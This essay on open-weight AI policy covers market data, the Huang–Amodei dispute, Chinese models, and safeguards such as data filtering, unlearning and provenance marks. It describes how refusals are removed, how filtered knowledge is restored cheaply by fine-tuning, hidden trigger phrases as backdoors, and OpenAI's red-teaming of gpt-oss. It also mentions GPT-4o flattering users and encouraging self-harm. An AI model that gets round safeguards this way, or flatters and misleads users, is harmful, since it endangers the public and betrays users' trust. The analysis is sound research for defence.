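OpenRouter's marketplace attracts developers who want to compare models, and the company has a commercial interest in giving them plenty to choose from. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from OpenAI, and anyone who runs a model privately. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that the most valuable uses of open models are on private systems, where outsiders can't measure them. Lambert writes a newsletter about open models and wants them to succeed, so has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

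These figures support the claim that open weights give customers a cheaper choice, but they give less support to the claim that open weights have broken up control of the industry. Most of the money spent on OpenRouter still goes to companies with closed models, which helps them pay for chips and researchers.

### Huang and Amodei

In July 2026 the chief executives of Nvidia and Anthropic, Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei, publicly disagreed over this question. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and some companies feared that the US government would restrict open weights in response.

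On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions. He wrote that open models "enable sovereignty", according to Fortune (2026), meaning that countries and companies can control the AI they depend on. The State of AI, a news site, quotes him as writing that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models."

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Reflection. They argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. They also argue that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid being tied to one supplier. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

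More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signing did not require anyone to publish anything. OpenAI and Google also signed, although both keep their strongest models closed.

Huang went to Washington on 28 July, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, and told reporters, "For the American industry, we need open weight for security" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026). In a second letter, Nvidia and dozens of other companies warned that broad restrictions would concentrate power in "a few closed providers". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who met Huang, found him persuasive and doubted the government could reverse the trend.

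Nvidia has a financial interest in open models. Cheaper models leave customers with more to spend on the hardware that runs them. Lambert adds that if a few very large customers dominate AI, they can design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Many smaller customers running open models would make that less likely.

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and critics accused it of protecting its closed models from competition. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses.

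He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But he mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, because a government might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

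Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He also wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Huang and Amodei are worried about different concentrations of power. Huang's open letters are about a few companies controlling a technology everyone else needs. Amodei is thinking about a state with the strongest model, and publishing a slightly weaker one would do little to stop that state. His answer mostly doesn't address Huang's concern, because democratic countries could have the best AI and three American companies could still own it.

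Amodei's proposals would also weaken Anthropic's competitors. With fewer chips and less distillation, Moonshot and Z.ai would probably publish weaker models. Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells chips. Neither man is neutral, though that doesn't make their security arguments wrong.

### Free weights and scarce chips

Just holding a compressed copy of K3.1 Pro in memory would take at least ten Nvidia H200s, a common data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. Large companies and some universities can afford them. A village clinic or a small newspaper will have to rent the model or use a much smaller one.

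People who rent an open model can at least change hosts if theirs raises its prices or reads their messages, but this depends on hosts having enough chips to compete. In November, Lambert wrote that smaller hosting companies were struggling to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much capacity. Hosts with chips could charge well above their costs, so he thinks open models are still far from a cheap commodity. Mozilla's September figures fit this view. The best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general index and still cost 60% as much.

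Chips are also unevenly spread across countries. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. A government outside the country that downloads a Chinese model to avoid depending on an American company may therefore still run it in an American data centre.

In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "fair access to compute and data" as well as responsible openness. The companies behind Huang's letter similarly asked the American government for more computing for start-ups and researchers, and neither request would make sense if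 free weights were enough.

### Why companies give models away, and why they stop

A company can make money by giving away something that customers use alongside its main product. Nvidia sells more chips if models are cheap, and Microsoft and Amazon can rent out the computers that run them. A developer that is behind its rivals can use free weights to attract users, then sell them hosting or a stronger closed model. Users benefit, but the company gives away only products whose revenue it can do without.

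The history of open-source software casts doubt on the idea that openness prevents concentration. According to the July letter, open-source software runs most of the internet and supports the systems of the world's largest technology companies. Those companies became dominant while using it. In *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Trivedi and Meysenburg of the think tank New America describe how the early, open internet gave way to a few large companies, partly because nobody made openness a priority. They warn that policymakers who dwell on the risks of open models will help the same companies dominate AI. They therefore want more than published weights, including shared technical standards that let people switch between models.

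Developers don't have to release the weights of their next model, and Meta and Alibaba have both kept newer models closed. Hedlin reports that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors doubt they can earn enough from free weights. Existing copies stay useful for a while, but a company that relies on one instead of paying for a closed model may find it badly out of date in two years.

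Huang's departure showed how much the American part of the ecosystem relied on one person. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reported that he resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Lambert expects much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end, although its financial reasons for supporting them have not changed. He made this prediction two days after the resignation, and it may turn out to be wrong.

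### Most strong open weights are Chinese

The main open-weight developers have changed within three years. In an October lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed the key releases since 2023. Those from 2023 all came from Meta and Mistral, while those from 2026 all came from Moonshot and Z.ai.

Customers have also moved to Chinese models. Seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese, and 凤凰网科技 reports that they account for 83% of the tokens that open-weight models process there. In one week of November, the leading Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week*.

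Money alone may not change this. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, says most of the best researchers work for a few American companies and the rest are split between too many start-ups. He says Moonshot's staff are probably as good as those of the leading American developers but have far less computing power. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, had recently released what Lambert called the best Western open-weight model in a while, but he judged it far behind K3.1 Pro.

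Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Kimi on somebody else's computer, or see what people ask it. Users of Moonshot's own interface don't have this protection. People often confuse the downloaded model with the hosted service when they discuss whether "a Chinese model" is safe.

Users depend on Moonshot in other ways. Moonshot chose what K3.1 Pro learned and which answers its training rewarded. A developer could train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and nobody can reliably rule this out by inspecting the weights. If Moonshot stopped publishing better models, users would have to find another source. In a Lawfare podcast about OpenAI's 2025 plan to publish weights, Ben Brooks raised the possibility of China using open-weight models to make other countries dependent on its technology.

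### Testing for censorship and slant

Testers can check for censorship by asking a model about subjects that the Chinese government restricts, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or the status of Taiwan. They should ask in several languages. They should also ask similar questions about other governments, since a model might avoid politics in general, and test the downloaded weights as well as the company's app, because the app may have an extra filter.

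CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The US government competes with China, so it would help if others repeated the test, which they can do because the weights are public. The result is also more than a year old and is not evidence of how K3.1 Pro behaves.

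Refusals are easy to count, but slant is harder to detect because a model can answer every question and still leave important facts out of a summary. Testers could have several models summarise the same news reports, then ask readers who don't know which model wrote each summary to look for omissions. American models need the same tests, since their developers also make choices about politics.

People can change what they dislike about an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. This is an advantage over a closed model with a slant. However, fine-tuning corrects only the problems somebody has noticed, and few organisations can retrain a model as large as Kimi.

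*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that open weights let activists fight authoritarian rule. An activist who runs a model on a laptop can work without any company keeping a record. However, the best open-weight models now come from a country whose government censors political speech. The activist's own government can also download them and, with far more computers, may get more out of them.

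### Power or only access?

Open weights give most individuals access to AI and a choice of who runs the model for them, but not power over AI, which is the ability to decide what it does and on what terms other people can have it. An organisation with its own hardware and engineers gets some of that power too. It can change its copy of the model, refuse updates and keep its data private, even if the developer objects.

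Open weights also give some bargaining power to people who never download them. A company can tell OpenAI that it will move its agents to Kimi unless the price falls. The threat works best for routine tasks, where a cheaper model is good enough. Customers who need the best model have less leverage, which may be why companies with closed models can still charge much more.

Kostanyan adds that relying on a few closed companies makes the whole economy fragile, because one fault or outage can affect thousands of businesses. Open weights help with outages, since another host can run the same model, but they help less with faults in the model itself. If thousands of businesses use copies of Kimi, every copy has the same flaws, and Moonshot cannot repair them for those businesses.

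None of this gives outsiders a say in the next model. They would need chips, data and people who know how to train one. Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open-weight models meet its standards for performance and safety. That might reduce dependence on China, but the developers would still decide how to train the models and the government would decide which ones to reward. The Swiss consortium has more of the power that Seger wants to spread. Its model is not among the strongest, but a public body trained it and can decide what to train the next one on.

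## Which protections remain after the weights are published?

Developers don't control the computers on which other people run open-weight models, whether the user is a hospital or a criminal, so they want protections that still work on those machines. Several exist, and the most promising are built into the weights. Researchers disagree about how well these work against someone who is trying to remove them.

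### What the developer gives up

| Measure | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests | The developer can check every request and reply | Filters cover only the developer's own service, and anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Monitor use | The developer can look for signs of misuse among all its customers | The developer can't see what people do with their copies |
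| Ban accounts | A banned customer loses the model | A banned customer can download the model or use another host |
| Repair faults | The developer can replace the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, but old copies keep working |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off | The developer can delete its own download page, but not other people's copies |

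In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it couldn't have made anybody switch.

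Taking down the official copy still helps a little. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that this slows the model's spread, and that a developer can make a faulty model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. People who just want a good model will probably switch, but those who like the old one because of its fault will not.

Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate filters alongside their models. A company building a chatbot for schools can use one to catch dangerous requests. The filter protects against accidents and unskilled misuse, but not against a person who runs the model without it.

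People who have the weights can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models without their safeguards, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Most people who want such a model therefore don't need the skill to alter one themselves, because they can download one.

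The largest models are harder to misuse in private. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a lot of hardware, most people will use it through a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts much as Moonshot does. But hosts may set different rules, and customers turned away by one host can try another or rent chips and run the model themselves.

### Training a model on less

Training a model to refuse requests does not remove the underlying knowledge. Some developers instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data.

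O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help somebody make a weapon, so they filtered the text in up to two steps:

1. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words. This caught 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.
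2. A small AI classifier read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed everything the program had flagged. A milder version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it nearly halved the number of documents removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The test questions covered facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Models can often pass multiple-choice tests like this without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers, for example, would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their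 scores on general subjects hardly changed.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times more than models whose protections were added after training. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled the protections added after training. This matters for ordinary users, such as a hospital that could remove a safeguard by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own notes.

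O'Brien and colleagues also tried giving the models false information about dangerous biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

The study's models were small and deliberately much weaker than the best models of their size, so the results may not carry over to a model with trillions of weights. The test measured factual knowledge, but making a weapon takes much more than that, including practical laboratory skills.

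### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand training steps cost little to run on a model this small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the protection in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. This assumes that the person already has suitable training text and knows how to use it.

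Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, ran their own test on protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and have relied on filtering the training data to make this safer. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, some on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones.

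The filter lowered the models' ability with viral proteins, and larger models lost more. Larger models ordinarily predict the effects of mutations better, but for viral proteins the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones. For other proteins, they gained 99% as much. However, further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost ability, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

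Most of the loss in the largest model came from a single family of viruses, so the filter may have done little to limit its ability with many others.

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Their results are compatible, because O'Brien's group compared filtering with other protections and Maiwald's group compared it with what an attacker could afford. The second comparison matters more for public safety, because a criminal group or a government can afford the few hundred dollars needed to overcome filtering.

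Someone who wants to restore the knowledge must also find the right material, prepare it and recognise whether the training has worked, which may be harder than paying for the training. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the data would be. The need for data probably stops many people who would otherwise just ask a chatbot. But only one skilled person has to succeed and post the result, as people have already done with versions of models that no longer refuse requests.

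### Training that resists later changes

Other researchers try to make unwanted knowledge hard to restore. Some methods, often called unlearning, alter a finished model, for example by scrambling its internal activity whenever a dangerous subject comes up while leaving the rest alone. Their inventors often report that the protection survives further training on thousands of examples. But when others have attacked the same kinds of protection, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

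Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed a subject while the model was still learning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

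suppression: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights, L is the model's error in predicting the next token, and ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest. η sets the size of an ordinary step, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The minus sign makes the model better at predicting the kept text, and the plus sign makes it worse at predicting medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained each model on medical papers until it could predict them as well as a model that had never had its data filtered:

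| Protection | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Removing individual medical words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

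Suppression multiplied the necessary training by about 20 in the larger model and by three in the smaller one. If the effect keeps growing with model size, the method could become much more useful. It had little effect on general ability, although it made the larger model slightly worse at biology than document filtering alone did.

But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the larger model's original training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the medical training beyond that point, the suppressed model eventually answered medical questions about as well as the one with individual words removed. Suppression slows an attacker down considerably, but an attacker needs very little training without it.

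These numbers look hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of further training, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer factual questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of scientific papers long before it learns many facts from them. Until researchers agree on a common test, the number of tokens a protection survives means little by itself.

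### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi

Moonshot tried filtering on a model close to the frontier. As the company trained K3.1 Pro further, it noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed the security material and tasks for the open-weight release but kept the general coding tasks.

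The company measured the effect with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. In each task, the model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program. It has three attempts to exploit the flaw and run its own code.

Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by removing material from its training. The published model solved 81% of hacking tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with nothing removed, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). K3, its predecessor, solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7%. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the published model is still far better at hacking than K3.

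This result shows that removing security material late in training can reduce a model's hacking ability, but doesn't keep it low as the model's general coding ability improves. One reason may be that Moonshot AI started late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the new model inherited whatever K3 had learned about security. Another likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails.

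Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison because they have only the filtered version, but they can test that version. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a closed model, in June. So even after filtering, K3.1 Pro was only a few months behind the leading closed models at this kind of task.

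Moonshot defends the release by saying that open weights should not extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is easy to understand, but the level of ability it allows rises whenever a company releases a stronger closed model. It can delay dangerously capable open-weight models, but it can't prevent them.

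### Knowledge that defenders need

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The open-weight model that Hugging Face's staff used to analyse July's attack might have been much less useful if its developer had removed all security material from its training.

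This objection is more serious for some subjects than for others. A hospital's chatbot does not need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, though a vaccine laboratory might. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much more of the same knowledge, because both must find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive security skills. In the studies they review, filtering worked best for entire fields of science or engineering, but poorly for general habits, such as toxic language, and for some narrow scientific topics.

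A developer could also make two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Similarly, an open-weight developer could publish the filtered weights and give verified defenders structured access to the full model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to produce both versions from one training run by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights and deleting that part from the public copy.

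This would help a vaccine laboratory that the developer already trusts. It would do less for a small security company that needs help during an attack and has never applied for access. Defenders would again depend on a developer to decide who qualifies.

### Supplying the missing material later

A model can use a fact from its prompt without having learned it in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A user can supply such text by hand or connect the model to a search tool that finds it.

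One unlearning method, circuit breaking, made the models much worse at using the summaries, so it complements filtering. But none of the protections, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the text. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other protections.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That is reasonable when the answer is a single fact in a summary, but less convincing for a long project, where a model might compare dozens of papers that its user couldn't understand. But human experts search for information in their field better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models, so a filtered model might choose poor searches or miss an error in what it finds. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this on large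 models. Such a test would be one of the most useful experiments to run, because it would show how much protection filtering still gives once a model can search the web.

### Tracing models and checking uploads

Provenance marks help investigators trace a model or a piece of text to its source. They don't prevent misuse, and even a perfect mark would identify only the model, not the person who used it. AISI compares them to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them.

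The software that runs a model can mark its output by slightly favouring certain words, which produces a pattern that a detector can recognise. Users of an open-weight model can avoid this mark by running the model with different software. Other marks are in the weights, either as a faint numerical pattern or as a response that only this model gives. These are harder to remove, but compressing the model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another can make many current marks undetectable.

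Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to test whether one model was derived from the other. This could show that a dangerous model on a download site is an altered copy of a well-known one. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. The methods also work less well on models derived from several others.

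A developer could in principle use cryptography to prove that it left certain documents out of training, without showing anyone the rest of the data. This would let a government check a claim like Moonshot's. For now, producing such a proof for a large model would take far too much computing.

Hosting sites can use such tools to find and remove models that break their rules. They are well placed to do this because they know what people upload and can stop further downloads from one place. But thousands of new models may arrive in a day, and testing each one is expensive, especially if the tests must cover what somebody could turn the model into. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify the models that violate their policies.

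A hosting site such as Hugging Face could test its most popular models carefully and use automatic comparisons to look for altered copies among all uploads. This would miss models that people share privately or post on less cooperative sites. Still, making an unsafe version harder to find would probably stop some of the people who can't make one themselves.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers need to solve to manage the risks of open-weight models. They divide them into five groups:

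| Group | Number | What researchers need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; which data gives rise to which abilities |
| Training methods | 3 | How to make unlearning last; how to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using dangerous material it is given |
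| Tests of altered models | 4 | How to build shared tests; which alterations represent the worst case; which attacks and defences are worth testing; how to check thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | 3 | Whether attackers can reconstruct the hidden part of a model that runs partly on the developer's computers; how to make such models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption could control access |
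| Provenance | 3 | How to make marks survive alterations; how to trace models' ancestry on a large scale; how to make proofs of training practical |

The problems in the third group deserve more attention than they get. A developer who tests only the model it plans to publish will miss what the model can do after someone alters it. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. They found mentions of filtering data for safety in six, but only gpt-oss came with tests of what a hostile user could turn it into. They found no mention of training designed to resist alteration in any of the ten. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but users can't rely on protections they don't know about.

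AISI's safeguards team considers data filtering and full-access audits before release the two most important measures. In a full-access audit, outside testers can alter the model and look for the worst it can do. An audit doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it gives the developer a reason to delay publication. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the same comparison as Moonshot, between models trained with and without the dangerous material. This would require extra training, but it would let researchers see where filtering works.

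Companies have little commercial reason to do any of this, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. A safeguard that survives 10,000 steps of hostile training doesn't make a model better at writing code, and a rival that leaves it out can gain users by releasing sooner.

Some protections don't depend on the model. Petropoulos and colleagues want companies that make DNA to screen orders more rigorously, and operators of power grids and nuclear plants to strengthen their cybersecurity. A DNA supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the customer whether the instructions came from an altered copy of Kimi, a closed model or a textbook.

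## How much danger does an open release add?

If a library book already explains how to do something dangerous, a model that repeats the explanation makes little difference. It makes more difference if it can also answer questions, notice mistakes and do part of the work. The harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

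Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a certain kind of fraud costs people £100 million a year, and would cost them £104 million if a company published a new model, the marginal risk is £4 million a year. This is true even if criminals use the model in half of all cases, because most of them would otherwise have committed the fraud with other tools. Similarly, if a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.10% to 0.12%, it adds two expected deaths a year. The marginal risk can be negative if the model helps people prevent more harm than it helps others cause.

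Before an open release, the harm with and without it can only be forecast, and afterwards nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The added danger also depends on what people would use instead. A model may add a lot compared with a search engine and almost nothing compared with another open-weight model from the month before, so a developer can choose the comparison that makes its release look safest. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a shared baseline is often hard to establish. The attacker matters too, since a beginner may gain a great deal from a model that teaches an expert nothing. Zhang also wants developers to say in advance which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money, organisation and time.

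Keeping a model closed prevents less harm if other people can rebuild it. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can rebuild specialised biology software when its developers publish only part of the method. If the agents can, publishing the software adds less risk than it appears to.

### Six steps for judging a release

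The standard method for estimating marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or nonprofits, but some worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models. They borrowed the method from computer security and divided it into six steps, which apply to phishing emails as follows:

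1. **Name the threat.** Say what the misuse is, who would commit it and with what resources. A lone scammer who wants credit card numbers is a different threat from a spy agency.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Scammers wrote convincing emails long before language models could.
3. **List the existing defences.** Email services and operating systems already filter out many malicious messages.
4. **Look for evidence that open models make things worse.** It isn't enough to show that a model can write such an email. The model must help scammers get past the filters, or fool more people, than the alternatives would.
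5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** They may be able to use the same models to improve the filters.
6. **State the assumptions.** The answer may change if models improve quickly or become much cheaper to run.

The fourth step includes a comparison with closed models, which people often assume are safer. A company that runs a closed model may not notice that a customer is using it to write phishing emails, because the emails can look like ordinary marketing until someone adds a malicious link. But the company can see that one account has requested a thousand similar emails, while nobody can see this when a scammer runs an open-weight model privately.

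Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse: phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. Those six studies could not, by themselves, show that open models had increased the danger, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

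They then worked through two cases themselves and found that open models added considerable risk for sexual images made without consent, but little for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no successful attack of this kind that used an open model.

That second judgement dates from February 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro now solves most of Moonshot's own hacking tasks, so estimates of marginal risk can go out of date within a few years or even months.

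The framework also has limits that its authors acknowledge. It gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, or to count what people lose if a developer keeps a model closed. It also can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet.

### Ten small increases

Comparing each release with the one before it can hide a large total. Suppose that the danger from some kind of misuse starts at 100, and that ten developers in turn publish models that each add 5% to the level before:

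100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

If ten developers release models in turn and each model raises the danger by 5%, the danger rises by about 63% in total, though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added only 5%. Researchers who rely on marginal risk acknowledge this problem. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used the concept to help OpenAI decide whether to publish gpt-oss. The paper warns that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump at any point, and that developers should therefore also consider the absolute risk.

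One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. If a government allowed a total increase of 15% over the starting level, the third release in this example would break the limit by bringing the total to nearly 16%. The third developer might reasonably complain that its model was no worse than the first two. A limit also works only if it binds everyone, because a developer in another country could publish the third model instead.

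Developers can make a similar argument about time. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, publishing now adds only four months of harm. This may be true of each developer taken separately. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody waits, and the release happens partly because they all thought it was inevitable.

The example is simplified, because a new model that replaces an equally capable one adds almost no risk, and defences can improve between releases. Judging a model by absolute risk could also mean blaming it for dangers that search engines and older models had already created. Marginal risk is therefore a better measure of what one developer's decision will change, but absolute risk is more useful to a government deciding whether it needs to act. A developer who reports only marginal risk leaves out the absolute risk, which is what the public most needs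 to know.

### OpenAI tries to make gpt-oss dangerous

Most developers had tested their open-weight models by checking how often they refused harmful requests. That test is of little use when users can remove the refusals. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the larger version to see how dangerous someone else could make it.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. They removed nearly all of the model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Under its internal rules, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared the retrained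 model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below this level. They also compared it with other open-weight models to estimate how much risk its release would add.

| Compared with | How the altered gpt-oss did in biology |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (closed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal, on average, on four outside tests |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (open-weight) | Slightly better at finding errors in laboratory instructions; 3–5 points better on the outside tests |
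| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | About equal on a test of practical know-how |
| Human experts | Better on long written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory instructions |

Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 in hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological ability that open-weight models already offered, but would not advance it significantly. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that even the altered model had not reached High.

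The researchers altered only their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger step beyond them than it was. Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The researchers had limited training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try training it on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had originally filtered out. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe the "net new harm" as limited, although they measured test scores rather than harm.

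OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise the method before it published the model. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those fully and one partly. The partly completed one was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not reveal them.

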